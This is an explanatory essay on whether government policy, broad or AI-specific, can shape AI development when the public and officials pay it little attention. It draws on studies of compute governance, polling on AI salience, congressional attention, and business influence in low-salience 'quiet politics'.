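# Whether policy can affect AI development when the public and governments pay AI research little attention

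## What does the question mean, and why might the answer be no?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines that can do work that normally requires human intelligence, such as translating a letter, planning a route or writing software. AI development is the research and engineering that makes those machines more capable. The field got its name in the 1950s, and for most of the time since then voters and legislators gave it little thought. Their attention rose sharply only after 2022. Some people concluded from the earlier lack of attention that broad policy changes could hardly affect AI research, and that there was therefore little point in arguing for them.

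People who worried about advanced AI were already debating this in 2013. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of such systems, wanted to know how well governments would cope with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly a person's range of abilities. For MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), Jonah Sinick looked at how policy-makers had handled comparable events.

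A policy *matters* here if it changes the pace, direction, location or safety of AI development, even if the change is unwelcome, as when a law drives laboratories abroad. *Policy leverage* is the size of the change compared with what would have happened without the policy. It is hard to measure because no one can observe that alternative. *Attention*, or salience, is how much an issue occupies people's minds and agendas. Public attention and government attention need separate measures, because the public can worry about an issue while officials do nothing, and a few officials can act on an issue the public has never heard of.

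### What AI development needs

Most modern AI is machine learning: the system finds patterns in examples, whereas older programs followed rules that experts wrote. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published in 2020 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies three basic components of machine learning: computing power, algorithms and data. GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI, shows how they combine. Engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They devised an algorithm with about 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next word. Then they ran it on high-performance computers for days while it improved its predictions.

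*Compute* is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs such models, and most of the money goes to it. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $9.7 billion in 2025. About 70% of that went to compute, with $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Staff and everything else took the other $2.9 billion. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* also covers two Chinese companies, Minimax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings imply that compute made up roughly 57% and 62% of their spending.

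Governments can also control compute more easily than the other inputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons: inspectors can detect large numbers of chips, sellers can withhold them, anyone can count them, and the supply chain runs through a few bottlenecks. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to control because copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. A government can influence compute by subsidising chip factories or by restricting exports, as the United States did in October 2022. This control may not last, because *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that countries could eventually make their own chips and that dangerous work may come to need less compute.

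Researchers are harder to count than chips, but they need visas and schooling, and governments control much of both. Copyright law affects which text and pictures a developer may train on, and privacy law affects which personal records it may use.

Electricity has become a constraint more recently. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and tripled it again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. An official who approves a power line or a building site may therefore affect AI without having thought about it. Governments also supply some of the money for AI through research grants and steer much more through tax credits and rules on foreign investment. Epoch AI puts the industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

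The last input, legal permission, is easy to overlook because developers mostly have it by default. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, describes the legal position in the United States. California's transparency law for the largest developers took effect in 2026. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators, but it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. A government could withdraw permission, attach conditions to it, or make developers liable for the harm their systems do.

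### Policies that name AI and policies that do not

A *broad policy*, such as immigration or tax law, affects much of society or the economy and is not aimed at AI. An *AI-specific policy* is a law, rule or programme aimed at AI. An *indirect lever* is any policy that affects AI through something AI needs. An indirect lever can be broad or AI-specific, because the term describes how a policy works rather than what it is about. For example, a chip export rule written to slow a rival's AI is both AI-specific and an indirect lever.

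*Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) argues that governments already had an AI policy, mostly without calling it one. The paper was answering people who thought any AI policy premature, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, who had called it "much too early to think about regulation". It offers an early classification of the policies involved. Direct AI policy openly governs AI-based technology, and includes rules for driverless cars and federal grants for AI research. Indirect AI policy changes AI development while nominally aiming at something else. Examples include patent law, computer science teaching, research tax credits, liability law and the minimum wage, since the price of labour affects how much a company gains by automating. "AI-relevant" policy, such as the planning of a city's transport, has little effect on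 AI, but the people who make it ought to know where AI is heading.

Indirect AI policy, such as patent law, is the hardest category for a sceptic to dismiss. But even if such policies can affect AI, the effect may be small. Brundage and Bryson write that education policy critically affects the supply of AI talent, though they don't estimate how much AI progress would change if a government taught more or less computer science. They identify where policy might influence AI without measuring how large the influence is.

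*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) ranks ten tools available to the US government under existing law by how likely the government is to apply them to AI for national security reasons.

| Lever | What the government does | Main deciders | Likelihood of use on AI, as judged in March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | Commissions projects and awards grants | White House science and budget bodies | In use; more likely |
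| Foreign investment restrictions | Limits foreign stakes in US companies | An interagency committee; the president | In use; more likely |
| Export controls | Limits sales of particular technologies abroad | Commerce and other departments; the president | In use; more likely |
| Visa vetting | Turns away some students and workers | Homeland Security and State | In limited use; more plausible |
| Expanded visa pathways | Admits more students and workers | Homeland Security and State | Major reform unlikely |
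| Secrecy orders | Blocks disclosure of patent applications | Patent office; defence agencies; the president | Perhaps in isolated cases |
| Prepublication screening | Reviews papers that researchers volunteer | Science, defence and intelligence agencies | Unlikely unless security concern rises substantially |
| Defense Production Act | Requires companies to supply goods for national defence | The president; Commerce and Defense | Unlikely unless security concern rises substantially |
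| Antitrust enforcement | Restrains companies with market power | Justice; Federal Trade Commission; courts | Unlikely for security ends |
| "Born secret" doctrine | Classifies all information on a technology from its creation | Energy, in the nuclear case | Very unlikely unless security concern rises substantially |

The list leaves out tax and intellectual property law, which work by changing incentives, and anything that would need a new statute. Fischer and colleagues count export controls and visa rules as "direct" because these act straight on what firms sell and whom they hire, but they are indirect levers by the definitions above. The rankings are also subjective, and they concern whether governments use a lever, not whether it works.

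Agencies or the president control most of these tools, so an official who already cares about AI can often use one without first winning over the public. But several of the most forceful tools depend on a rise in national security concern, which is a form of government attention.

### The sceptical argument

None of this yet answers the sceptic, whose case runs as follows.

1. Few officials think about AI research, so nobody writes policy with it in mind.
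2. The field is small, so general policy barely touches it.
3. Private companies would go on regardless.
4. Anyone with a computer can do the work, so no government could stop it.
5. Politics will have changed before advanced AI arrives, so nothing that a government does now will last long enough to count.

Therefore policy, and broad policy above all, can hardly affect AI development.

The premises back one another up, so refuting one leaves most of the case intact. If officials do begin to write rules for AI, companies can dodge them. If companies comply, hobbyists still don't have to. Even if the rules bind everyone, they will lapse before the systems that matter exist.

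For a long time, it was fair to say that officials gave AI little thought. Brundage and Bryson, who reject the sceptic's conclusion, found in 2016 that Washington had made no substantial effort to build up its capacity to govern AI. They describe how the Department of Transportation had to ask NASA to help investigate reports that Toyota cars were accelerating on their own. Refuting the premise would require finding officials who made consequential AI policy while the public paid little attention. Even if the premise is true, the inference from it is weak, since a law can affect AI whether or not its drafters had heard of it. To reach the conclusion that policy cannot affect AI, the sceptic must also rely on the small size of the field.

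In January 2014, Sinick and a co-author at MIRI estimated that AI made up about a tenth of computer science research. They estimated that roughly $56 million of the $636 million the US National Science Foundation spent on computer science in 2011 went to AI, assuming that three programmes had split one budget line equally. These figures are rough, and the field's small size could support either answer. If a few funders and research groups account for most of the work, according to the MIRI post, someone might influence the whole field through any one of them. A change in one grant programme or visa category may also affect a small field more than a large one. The test is whether AI researchers, companies or spending moved when a general law changed, compared with a similar group that the law did not affect.

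Sceptics have predicted for years that companies would carry on regardless of policy. Fischer and colleagues note that AI firms could sue the government, move abroad or threaten to. Koonin contrasts AI laboratories with banks. Supervisors have power over a bank because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI laboratory that found supervision intolerable could relocate, disperse its operations or publish its models for anyone to use. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) applied similar reasoning to states and argued that regulating AI research would only empower "the worst nations on earth".

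This objection has two weaknesses. First, if a company moves abroad to escape a law, the law has changed where AI is developed, which is one way policy can matter. Second, the objection applies mostly to policies that restrain AI development. McGinnis thought regulation infeasible but still wanted the government to fund "friendly" AI, arguing that support would make it more likely to emerge before more dangerous kinds. That argument depends on policy having considerable influence. Evidence against the premise would be a case where companies built something different, or built it later, because of a policy, and no rival filled the gap.

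Policy might also fail because individuals can do AI research on their own computers, out of regulators' sight. In 2013, people often argued from prices that since a child could learn to program on a $35 machine, governments could never prevent secret AI research. Scherer made the argument more carefully in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Nuclear plants and chemical works are visible and expensive, so regulators know who runs them and where. AI work is discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure, and diffuse, because contributors may be strangers on different continents. People can take part from a garage or a dorm room. Ten years later, Koonin wrote that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice".

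The resources needed to contribute code to a project are not enough to train a model at the frontier. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. Anthropic used $4.1 billion of compute, and nobody does that work in a dorm room. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a 2025 campaign web page from If Anyone Builds It, uses this point to argue for a ban, which it says need not be very invasive because cutting-edge AI takes so many specialised chips and so much power. Koonin's best rejoinder is that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented machines looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast. But GPT-3 was more than twice that size in 2020. Parameter counts are a poor guide to ability, but the example does suggest that the work hardest to detect is some way behind the frontier.

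It is hard to say how far behind the leaders a developer with few chips would be. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments and other research, and a competitor who learns what worked can avoid much of that spending. So the premise could be false of the leaders and partly true of those who follow them. It would be entirely false if nobody got near the frontier without a large stock of chips, and if governments changed what buyers could build by withholding chips.

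The claim that politics will have moved on depends on a guess about when advanced AI will arrive. A 2013 version of the claim compared early AI policy to asking ancient Rome for a policy on nuclear weapons. *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives* (2018), published in the libertarian Cato Institute's online magazine, Cato Unbound, recalled a 1966 prediction that a computer system could treat several hundred psychiatric patients an hour. It said that half a century later the apps that had tried were little more than toys, and that it was "far too soon" for AI policy. Two years later, GPT-3 was writing passages that 88% of readers found convincingly human. Brundage and Bryson had argued the opposite, that policy can matter most in a technology's early stages. They would be right if laws, agencies or habits formed while AI got little attention outlasted the governments that made them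 and limited the choices of later ones. The claim that politics will have moved on also fails if advanced AI arrives while today's institutions are still in place.

Others in 2013 held a rival view. They agreed that governments could do little in the near term, because human-level AI seemed far off and hardly anyone was interested, but they thought governments would have enormous power once they cared. If the US government became convinced that an American project was dangerous, it would cite national security and shut the project down. Secret projects would leak, as the National Security Agency's secrets had just leaked through Edward Snowden. The government might sabotage projects abroad, and it could spend a great deal on AI if it decided AI was important. Companies would lobby against these measures or move their laboratories to Europe or South Korea. Doubters replied that the United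 States could not even shut down the Chinese army's hackers.

On that view, policy needs public and government attention to have leverage. Koonin, writing in a year when state legislators introduced some 370 AI measures, expects policy's limits to remain however much attention AI gets. He accepts that governments can regulate how hospitals or employers use AI and can force some openness on developers at home, but he denies that any one country can constrain what the world's developers build. The two positions predict different things about the years after 2022. If policy's leverage grew with attention, neglect had been the main obstacle; if it did not grow despite the many new bills, the obstacles lie in the technology and in rivalry between states. A policy that clearly changed AI development while attention was still low would count against both positions.

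## How much attention does AI get from the public and from governments?

The sceptic's first premise was that few officials think about AI research. The available measures of attention differ widely, so whether that was ever true, and when it stopped being true, depends on the measure.

### How researchers measure attention

The usual test of public attention is an open-ended question. For Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a long-running American series, interviewers ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, and staff sort the answers into categories. Interviewers don't suggest answers, so an issue is counted only if people think of it themselves. The Weidenbaum Center's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* describes a similar survey, which has asked more than 10,000 people such a question since 2023. This method picks up only what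 people rank first or nearly first, so an issue that everyone ranked sixth would score close to zero. The categories can also hide concern about AI, because Gallup has one for "Advancement of computers/technology" but none for AI, and staff might count a respondent who fears losing a job to AI under unemployment.

A closed question, in which people choose from a list, makes answers easier to compare but prompts answers people might not have thought of themselves. In a July survey, Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asked which one issue people most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. Half the sample answered in their own words, and half chose from five issues or "other". In the first group, 4% named healthcare, compared with 19% in the second. AI was not on the list, and at most 3% used "other" to bring it up.

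Counts of news articles are easy to collect and go back decades, but many articles that contain the words "artificial intelligence" are about something else. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 articles and judged only 74 of them to be about AI. One article they excluded was about military research and mentioned AI as an example.

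Researchers measure government attention to AI by counting hearings, bills, mentions in parliamentary debates and legislators' online posts. These are all public acts that politicians choose partly for an audience. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and most bills never become law. A legislator can post about AI and do nothing more, while an official drafting an export rule may say nothing in public for months. So these counts probably overstate legislators' attention and understate that of agencies.

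### From 2012 to ChatGPT

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied three decades of New York Times articles for *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and found that discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009. Congress did not hold its first hearing on AI until 30 November 2016, about sixty years after the field got its name. Senator Ted Cruz chaired it, and the witnesses included Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which was then less than a year old.

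Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether the public's attention to AI led or followed that of Congress. He collected 4,895,518 public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, all from January 2017 to December 2019. As a proxy for the national mood, he added 5,773 New York Times articles that mention artificial intelligence. He used keyword lists to identify messages and articles about economic innovation, ethics, or competition between countries, and a message could fall into more than one category.

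Members of Congress wrote only 1,477 messages about AI, or about nine and a half a week for the whole of Congress, while the public wrote about 31,000 a week.

Schiff counted the messages by week and applied two statistical methods. The first, a regression on two groups at a time, tests whether weeks with unusually many messages from one group were also busy weeks for the other. Busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks, and two unrelated series can look connected if both rise, so Schiff used a standard time-series model, ARIMA, to allow for this. The second, vector autoregression, models the public, Congress and the newspaper together and tests whether each group's messages help predict the others' over the next two weeks.

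With the first method, when public messages rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series usually varies), members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages than usual that week. Schiff puts this at 22% above the baseline, which assumes a baseline of 6.7 congressional messages a week. The study's own totals imply about 9.5, which would make the increase 16%. A similar rise in newspaper coverage was associated with 13% more messages from Congress, and a rise in congressional messages was associated with only 2% more from the public.

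The contrast between 22% and 2% is also weaker evidence of who led than it looks. The two links were about equally significant statistically, and a count of a few messages a week naturally swings by larger percentages than a count in the tens of thousands. The second method gives better evidence because it accounts for what came first. In that analysis, the public's messages explained 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention to AI, and Congress had no such influence on the public. Schiff notes that this differs from the findings of Barberá and colleagues, who studied 100 policy topics in 2019 and concluded that the general public did not lead Congress.

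Public attention led congressional attention on AI in general and on innovation, but the link was weaker on ethics, where it could have been chance, and almost absent on international competition. Yet congressional attention grew most on ethics, which went from almost none of members' AI messages in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Something other than the wider public must have interested Congress in ethics. Schiff raises the possibility of a divide between the public and an elite, and mentions that academics and civil society groups concentrated on the subject.

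Schiff does not claim to have shown that the public caused Congress to pay attention. A scandal or a product launch could have drawn the attention of both. He thinks this less likely because the influence seemed to run only from the public to Congress, but if people on Twitter react to news faster than congressional offices do, an outside event would produce the same pattern. The models leave out elections, the congressional data are sparse, and people who use the hashtag #AI are not typical voters. The study also measures what members of Congress wrote about, which may have had little to do with what they did.

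Even so, Congress was aware of AI by 2019. Officials seem to have ignored for longer that some companies were aiming to build AGI. On 23 December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT was released, Ozzie Gooen posted *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about advanced AI. Gooen thought that a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal would cause alarm, whereas governments treated companies openly trying to build AGI much like any other promising AI business. He guessed that officials dismissed the companies' claims as marketing. He also thought that governments could start paying attention quickly, especially in the United States. He wrote the post fast and described himself as uncertain and no expert on government, so it is evidence of how things looked to one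 concerned observer.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free, on 30 November 2022. Bruinsma and colleagues found that opinion articles about AI in Sweden became much more frequent from January 2023. Most of the increase came from articles about short-term risks, such as biased facial recognition. Articles about long-term risks, including human extinction, increased less.

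In the Swedish study, academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, people from companies 15, politicians 14, and people from non-governmental organisations 10. Teams from companies and universities wrote the other four. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite, rather than a political one, is leading the debate. That would be a change, because earlier research found that Swedish voters followed the parties' views on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s. In their articles, the politicians mostly left risk out of their main argument, and they never wrote about long-term risk.

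Counting authors does not show whether anyone followed their lead. Editors may prefer professors on a technical subject, and a few people can make up a large part of a small sample. One mathematician, for example, wrote four of the eleven articles on long-term risk. Schiff's method is better for finding out who moved first, but it treats everyone outside Congress and the New York Times as "the public", including any professors who used the hashtag. Neither study found that politicians led, and the two are compatible if experts started the conversation, other people took it up, and legislators came later.

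Legislatures did catch up. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about the field, reported that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose 21% from 2023 to 2024, to about nine times their level in 2016. In 2026 American state legislators introduced the roughly 370 AI measures that Koonin counted. Counts of mentions have the same flaw as news counts, since a speech that mentions AI in passing counts as much as one entirely about AI, but passing mentions alone can't explain a ninefold rise.

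### Many people worry, but few put AI first

In American polls from 2026, AI looks either negligible or pressing depending on the question. Some polls asked about AI's effects on people's own lives. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports on workers' fears for their jobs, and *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) on views of the buildings that house AI chips. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Pew Research Center, 2026) covers a survey that asked how important each of 16 issues was to people's votes. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, senior congressional staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters.

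| Question | Who answered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, in own words (September) | US adults | 1% named computers or technology | Gallup |
| One issue candidates should talk about, in own words (July) | US adults | 2% named technology or AI | Pew Research Center |
| Voters' top three issues (spring) | Senior congressional staff | 6% included AI or data centres | Punchbowl News |
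| Could technology make your job obsolete? (September) | US workers | 27% worried | Saad |
| How important is AI to your vote? (October) | Registered voters | 44% said very important | Pew Research Center |
| View of leaders who back data centres nearby (October) | Registered voters | 61% disliked them | Pew Research Center |
| An AI data centre in your area (May) | US adults | Seven in ten opposed it | Jones |

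A voter who calls AI very important may say the same of ten other issues. In the October survey, AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just ahead of the size of the federal government, while 84% of voters called the economy very important. Voters who backed Democratic candidates were more likely to call AI very important (54%) than those who backed Republicans (34%).

The open-ended results are low partly because many people name no issue. In Pew's July survey, 27% gave no answer or said they did not know, so among those who did name an issue, closer to 3% named AI or technology. That share is still tiny, though it may have grown. When Pew asked registered voters a similar question by telephone in June 2018, its published list included infrastructure and mental health at 1% each but had no category for technology. Worry about jobs is easier to track over time. In 2026, 27% of workers feared that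 technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier.

When Punchbowl News asked congressional staff to choose voters' top three issues, their answers were close to the results of the open-ended polls. Only 6% chose AI or data centres (7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans), while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. The answers show how little electoral pressure staff expected over AI, but not how much staff cared about it themselves. Staff can also misjudge voters. Only 5% chose voting rights and protecting democracy, but in October 73% of voters called the future of democracy very important to their vote.

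### The 2026 midterms

Early in 2026 Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, predicted that AI would be "background music" in the year's politics, adding to economic anxieties without dominating the campaign. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, which reported the prediction, gave electricity as an example. Electricity prices had risen 6.9% in 2025, and data centres accounted for about 40% of the growth in demand for power. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger had already won the governorship while arguing that data centres should pay their fair share for power. The AI industry put about $150 million into the midterms.

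In the midterm exit poll that CBS News (2026) reported, voters who had to pick their most important issue from a list chose the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, described AI as a newly prominent issue and said candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

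One reason may be that voters could not tell which party to reward. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) found that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with at most 33% on any of the other eleven subjects in the survey.

The campaign also shows a flaw in the open-ended polls. Someone whose electricity bill has gone up because of data centres will probably tell a pollster about the cost of living, and the pollster will count the answer as a concern about the economy. The 1% and 2% figures therefore understate how much AI affects what voters care about, though they are still a fair measure of how many people think of AI as a political issue in its own right.

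### Is this attention to AI research?

Most of this attention goes to subjects other than AI research. Voters in 2026 were thinking about jobs, bills, chatbots and data centres near their homes. The Swedish opinion articles were similar, even though academics wrote many of them. Coders labelled 16 of the 74 articles as mainly about ethics, 10 as about regulation and only three as about research, and those three called for more research. Schiff's headings do not include AI safety, which he says became more prominent later, so his data cannot show whether anyone in Congress was thinking about what AI laboratories were trying to build.

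People express opinions about AI research when asked. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed Americans in late 2021 and again in 2023, and found that opposition to building AI with minds of its own had grown. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. But people can agree with a survey statement without having thought about it before or ever thinking about it again. In the 2021 survey, 37% supported legal rights for sentient robots, when hardly any politician was discussing the idea. Answers like these suggest how the public might react if the subject came up, but they don't show that people are already paying attention to it.

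Public opposition to data centres can affect AI development without being about AI, just as a broad policy can. Someone may oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity prices and have no view on AI research. But the same chips can train new models and serve customers, so if enough towns refuse permission to build data centres, compute becomes scarcer and research may slow down.

Some officials began paying attention to AI before most of the public did, so the sceptic's premise stopped being true of the two groups at different times. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the AI messages from members of Congress concerned international competition, a subject on which Schiff found almost no sign of public influence. Most of the public began to notice AI three years later, when ChatGPT was released. The United States imposed its October 2022 chip export controls about eight weeks before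 that release, when few voters were thinking about AI but some officials clearly were. The controls can therefore be used to test whether policy can affect AI development without public attention, but not whether it can do so when the government isn't paying attention either.

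## Who shapes policy when few people are watching?

Governments keep making rules on subjects that voters ignore. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, argues that business gets the policies it wants when the public isn't paying attention. Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias, who write about American politics, argue that Congress works best under those conditions because the two parties can then cooperate. Culpepper's advice to anyone who wants a new policy is nearly the opposite of theirs, but if either account is right, a government can make consequential policy on a subject that hardly anyone follows.

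### Quiet politics

Culpepper uses *quiet politics* to mean rule-making on issues the public ignores, where organised business tends to prevail. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the last chapter of his book on the subject, Culpepper (2010) states his thesis: "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

*Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) explains why companies have more influence over policy when voters pay little attention. Technical rules require knowledge that companies have and governments often lack. Governments also want companies to invest, so they need to find out what companies want. A politician who knows little about an issue, and expects to win no votes with it, has no reason to overrule the people who know it best. The politician listens to their lobbyists or hands the problem to a committee of experts, many of whom work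 for the companies concerned. Companies can have this influence without bribes or campaign donations. Once voters care, the politician has a reason to overrule business, because seeming to favour it could lose an election. Companies can still pay for lobbyists, but they now have to compete with everyone else who has a view on the issue.

Culpepper's main evidence comes from the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. He compared France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers can lead to layoffs and undo bargains between managers and unions, yet voters rarely think about the rules that govern them. Political parties mostly ignored the subject, and organised managers determined the outcome. French managers accepted an active market in takeovers, while German managers kept hostile bids rare. This difference supports Culpepper's case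 because it suggests that the rules followed what managers wanted rather than a trend common to all rich countries.

He contrasts takeovers with executive pay, which managers also care about but which voters notice. When the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, Morgan and Ibsen write, the Swiss public learned how much its managers had earned, and campaigners later forced a referendum on "fat-cat" salaries. Business opposed the proposal, but 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013. Business might have lost that fight even with less coverage, though, because executive pay, unlike takeover law, is something anyone can understand and resent.

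Business also wins some disputes that get a lot of public attention. Swiss companies defeated a proposed inheritance tax by warning that investment would leave the country. When German banks objected to new European rules on how much capital they had to hold, they drew attention to the issue themselves, persuading unions and other companies that small firms would find it harder to borrow. The European Union loosened the rules. Attention seems to hurt business less when companies agree with one another and can present their interest as everyone's.

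*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) responds to a decade of such cases and to the rise of populist parties. Culpepper concedes that business has lost some of its advantages. Populists tell voters to distrust experts, and companies in the same country increasingly want different things. Large companies, especially the technology giants, now lobby for themselves more than through associations, which lets governments play them off against each other, as the British government did with its banks after the 2008 financial crisis. But he maintains that quiet politics is "alive and well". Ireland kept its tax bargain with American technology companies through the crisis and years of austerity. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks while still making deals with German carmakers.

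Culpepper also gives more weight than before to *structural power*, the influence a company has because a country depends on its investment. A carmaker that employs thousands of people hardly needs to lobby for a government to consider its wishes. Unions can make quiet deals too, as powerful ones in Denmark do. The advantage goes to whoever has expertise and access, and business usually has more of both.

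AI companies are well placed to shape policy when few people are watching. They employ many of the people who understand the most capable models, and their enormous capital spending gives governments a reason to keep them happy. They had much less money in 2016, but Washington had made no serious effort by then to build its own expertise on AI, so officials could hardly argue with them.

### Does money count for more on ignored issues?

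If Culpepper is right, money from interest groups should influence legislators most when voters are distracted. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2024) tested this on 666 votes in the US House of Representatives from 2005 to 2018. Members were more likely to vote against their constituents' preferred position the more money they had received from groups that opposed it. The effect was significantly larger when natural disasters and similar events pushed politics out of the news.

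A disaster is unrelated to the contents of a bill, so this is better evidence than a comparison of famous issues with obscure ones, which differ in many ways besides fame. Still, a disaster distracts people for only days or weeks, while the public ignored AI research for decades. A member of Congress can be fairly sure that nobody will ever check a vote on such a subject.

Studies that do compare issues point the same way. *PACs, issue context, and congressional decisionmaking* (Witko, 2006) examined 20 legislative proposals and found that political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend campaign money, could influence how members of Congress voted on issues that were neither visible nor ideological. On visible, ideological issues, PACs were more likely to influence how actively members took part. In the European Union, *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media* (Stevens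 and De Bruycker, 2020) found that rich groups had more influence than poor ones, except on issues prominent in the news. Stevens and De Bruycker's journal article, *Influence, affluence and media salience*, draws on 183 surveys of lobbyists involved in 41 policy issues, so it depends on lobbyists' own accounts.

*Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (Serlin and You, 2025) found a different result for lobbying in Congress on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade. Groups do not have to disclose which members they lobby, so Serlin and You inferred this from which members each group's lobbyists gave campaign money to. Conservative groups tended to lobby members from conservative districts. Lobbying had only a small effect on votes, and on average it moved members closer to opinion in their districts. On trade it moved them further away, because pro-business groups lobbied members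 from conservative districts that wanted protection from imports.

These results are evidence against the idea that lobbying always works by turning legislators against voters. They are weaker evidence against Culpepper's argument, because voters have views on all four subjects. In 2019, voters in most districts probably had no settled opinion on AI research for a lobbyist to reinforce.

Interest groups may also get what they want in parts of laws that voters don't look at. *Frankenstein's bills* (Kellogg, 2026) used text analysis to measure how far sections of French, American and EU laws strayed from the subject in the law's title. Where groups spent more on lobbying, laws contained more off-topic material, though not on issues that the public followed closely. This is a master's thesis that depends on measures Kellogg devised, and it finds only an association. Legislators also add unrelated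 sections to win over colleagues. The thesis deserves much less weight than the study of House votes, but it suggests looking for AI policy inside bills about other subjects.

### Secret Congress

Bazelon and Yglesias set out their "Secret Congress" thesis in June 2021 in Slow Boring, Yglesias's newsletter, when commentators were complaining that Congress could pass nothing. In President Obama's last two years, Congress had rewritten federal school policy, authorised $305 billion for infrastructure and banned plastic microbeads from cosmetics. Under President Trump it had tightened the rules on shell companies and put $35 billion into clean energy research. In 2021 a bill authorising $250 billion for science, technology and semiconductor production passed the Senate with 68 votes. All of these measures had support from both parties, and few voters had heard of any of them.

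Bazelon and Yglesias think obscurity was the cause. Passing a well-known bill makes the president look successful, so members of the other party have a reason to oppose it even if they like its contents. Their voters increasingly judge them by party, and the most committed would rather see them fight than compromise. The political scientist Frances Lee has found that the parties move further apart on an issue when the president champions it. But members of Congress are unlikely to lose a primary election over a bill that voters haven't heard of.

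The causation could also run the other way, because bills that nobody opposes pass easily and make dull news. *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship*, an article in the student magazine Brown Political Review, raises this problem and points to the infrastructure act of 2021, which passed the Senate with votes from both parties despite heavy press coverage.

The COVID-19 relief bills are an even bigger counterexample. In March 2020, with the whole country watching, Congress passed the $2 trillion CARES Act almost unanimously. *On the Congress Beat* (Curry, Lee and Oldham, 2025) examined how the press covered such bills. More than half of the articles in major newspapers focused on conflict and stalemate, and only about a third on progress, according to a podcast interview about the results, *How Does Media Affect Our Perceptions of Congress?* (Kosar and Oldham, 2024). Reporters who cover Congress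 have to write nearly every day, so months of stalemate produce far more articles than a quick agreement. This could make attention and gridlock seem more closely connected than they are.

Bazelon and Yglesias also need a better comparison. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD-Led Study Finds Congressional Lawmaking Remains Largely Bipartisan*, Curry and Lee found that new laws are as bipartisan as ever. If most laws pass with votes from both parties, a list of obscure bipartisan laws proves little. To support their thesis, Bazelon and Yglesias would have to show that obscure bills pass more often than similar bills that people noticed, but they never count the obscure bills that failed.

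*Collective Representation in Congress* (2025) provides half of that comparison, using surveys that asked tens of thousands of Americans about 103 prominent issues before Congress from 2006 to 2022. Congress did what the majority wanted on 55% of them, either by passing something popular or by not passing something unpopular. When Congress went against the majority, it was usually by failing to pass a popular bill, and usually because of the Senate. Of the popular bills that needed both chambers' approval, the House passed 87% and the Senate 54%.

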